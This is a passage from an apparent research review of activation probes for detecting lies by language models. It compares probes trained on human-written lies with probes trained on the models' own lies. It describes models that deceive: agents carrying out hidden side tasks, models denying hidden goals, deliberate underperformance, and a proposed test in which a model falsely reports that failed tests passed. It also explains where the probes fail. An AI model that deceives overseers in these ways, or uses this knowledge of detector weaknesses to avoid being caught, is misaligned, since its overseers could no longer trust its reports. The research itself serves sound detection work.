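| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, bare | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, bare | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With bare statements, all three probes missed many more misleading truths than lies. They did considerably better with dialogue, and Berger takes this as a sign that false statements are easier to recognise as deceptive when they answer someone. A simpler possibility is that the dialogue probes were flagging irrelevance. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which hardly answers the question. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies.

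Berger wrote the misleading answers and had the models read them, so the models weren't trying to deceive anyone during this test. In a separate experiment, Llama and Gemma could pick the misleading truth when asked to deceive without lying. A probe for a model's own misleading truths would have to be tested on answers the model picked in this way.

### Human-written lies as training data

The same limitation affects any plan to train probes on human lies. Al Zami and colleagues, citing Kirch and colleagues, note that probes do worse when trained on text the model didn't write.

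One likely reason is that a model's own words are fairly predictable to it, while other people's are less so, and a probe can end up measuring that difference. In von Klinski and colleagues' probability test, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored only 0.40 when wrong answers were the more probable ones, which suggests that this is a real risk. Another likely reason is that a pasted-in lie may skip the preparation that Huan and colleagues saw before Llama's instructed lies.

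The biggest obstacle with human lies is that the text may not contain the facts that would expose them. A paid review of the Harbourview, for example, doesn't disclose that the writer never stayed there. A model's activations can reflect the lie only through faint cues in the wording, so a probe trained on such reviews would probably inherit all the weaknesses of a text detector. Lies identifiable from context, such as a fake review that a newspaper has already exposed, are more promising.

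Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide strong evidence that this can work. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something established earlier. Many ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes", which was true in some conversations and false in others. For nearly all the models they probed, the text came entirely from other models or existing datasets.

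They then tested the probes on AI agents working on computer tasks, some with instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and filled in the answer themselves:

score = probe("No") − probe("Yes")

Subtracting one from the other removes what the situation contributes to both. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language model given only the agent's actions. Probes also worked on lies that no reader could detect. In one case, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

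So a probe doesn't need to be trained on the model's own words if its training data are large and varied enough. Training on the model's own words also doesn't ensure that a detector will work on new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to classify lies that the models themselves had told. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training helped more with new kinds that were superficially similar to the familiar ones. For example, training on one kind of false claim to lack an ability helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to lack an ability.

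Most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples put the false statement in the assistant's turn of the conversation, so the model processed it as something it had said. A fake review or a fraudulent email would be someone else's statement, so their success doesn't show that human lies would work as well.

### Proof that the model knew better

All these scores depend on the researchers having labelled the lies correctly, which requires knowing what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. The model isn't lying in either case, so a probe that doesn't flag the statement is correct. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

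They then trained 13 models of their own and checked each model's written reasoning for the hidden belief. One model learned that its user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When she asked it to translate a sentence about her trip to a bakery into French, it used the feminine "allée". This is good evidence of the hidden belief because the task never mentioned gender. The stronger of the two base models they used behaved as intended on 78% of such tasks.

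The deceptive-person probe's balanced accuracy fell from 85% on lies that a prompt had called for to 52% on these models. A probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%. The thresholds explain part of the drop, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

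To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its belief by some other means, so they can test probes only on lies that another method can already expose. A team at Google DeepMind argues that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hopkins and colleagues also had trouble with labeling, and about a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. They also wonder whether a model playing a company's press officer believes the company's story while playing the part.

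These objections weaken the negative results at least as much as the positive ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work well in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes failed, so the earlier failure was probably due in part to narrow training data or simple probes.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments compares a model's activations as it reads a person's lie with its activations as it tells the same lie. In such a comparison, writing style would be the most obvious confound. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on numerical summaries of text to catch models that were deliberately underperforming. Because the detectors had learned to recognise the writer, they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2%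 when all the texts came from the same model.

One way round this is to use a single sentence throughout, such as "All the tests passed." The model would first see a log showing that the tests had failed, and a neutral question would confirm that it had understood. In half the trials, a programmer who has also read the log sends the sentence to her manager. In the other half, the model is the one reporting to the manager, and the researcher keeps only the trials in which it chooses to write that sentence. Each half also needs a version in which the sentence is equally false but deceives nobody, for instance because the manager has asked for a made-up example to put in a template. The two directions would be

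d_human = average h(programmer lies) − average h(programmer writes an example)

d_own = average h(model lies) − average h(model writes an example)

The topic, wording and falsehood are the same on both sides of each subtraction, so the difference should mostly reflect deception. The researcher could then test whether d_human ranks the model's lies above its harmless examples, and whether d_own does the same for the programmer's. She would need to compare both with random directions and with an unrelated contrast, such as flatterers against critics, which did so well on Liars' Bench. A single sentence would be too little to support a general claim, so she would also need to repeat the test with misleading truths and other subjects.

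She could also measure d_human in the base model, before any assistant exists, and track it through post-training. If the direction were already present and the assistant's lies later aligned with it, that would strongly suggest that the assistant's lying draws on what the model learned about people. She could then use steering to test whether this direction affects the assistant's behavior. If steering against d_human made the assistant report the failed tests more often than steering in random directions did, the model would be using its representation of human lying to produce its own lies.
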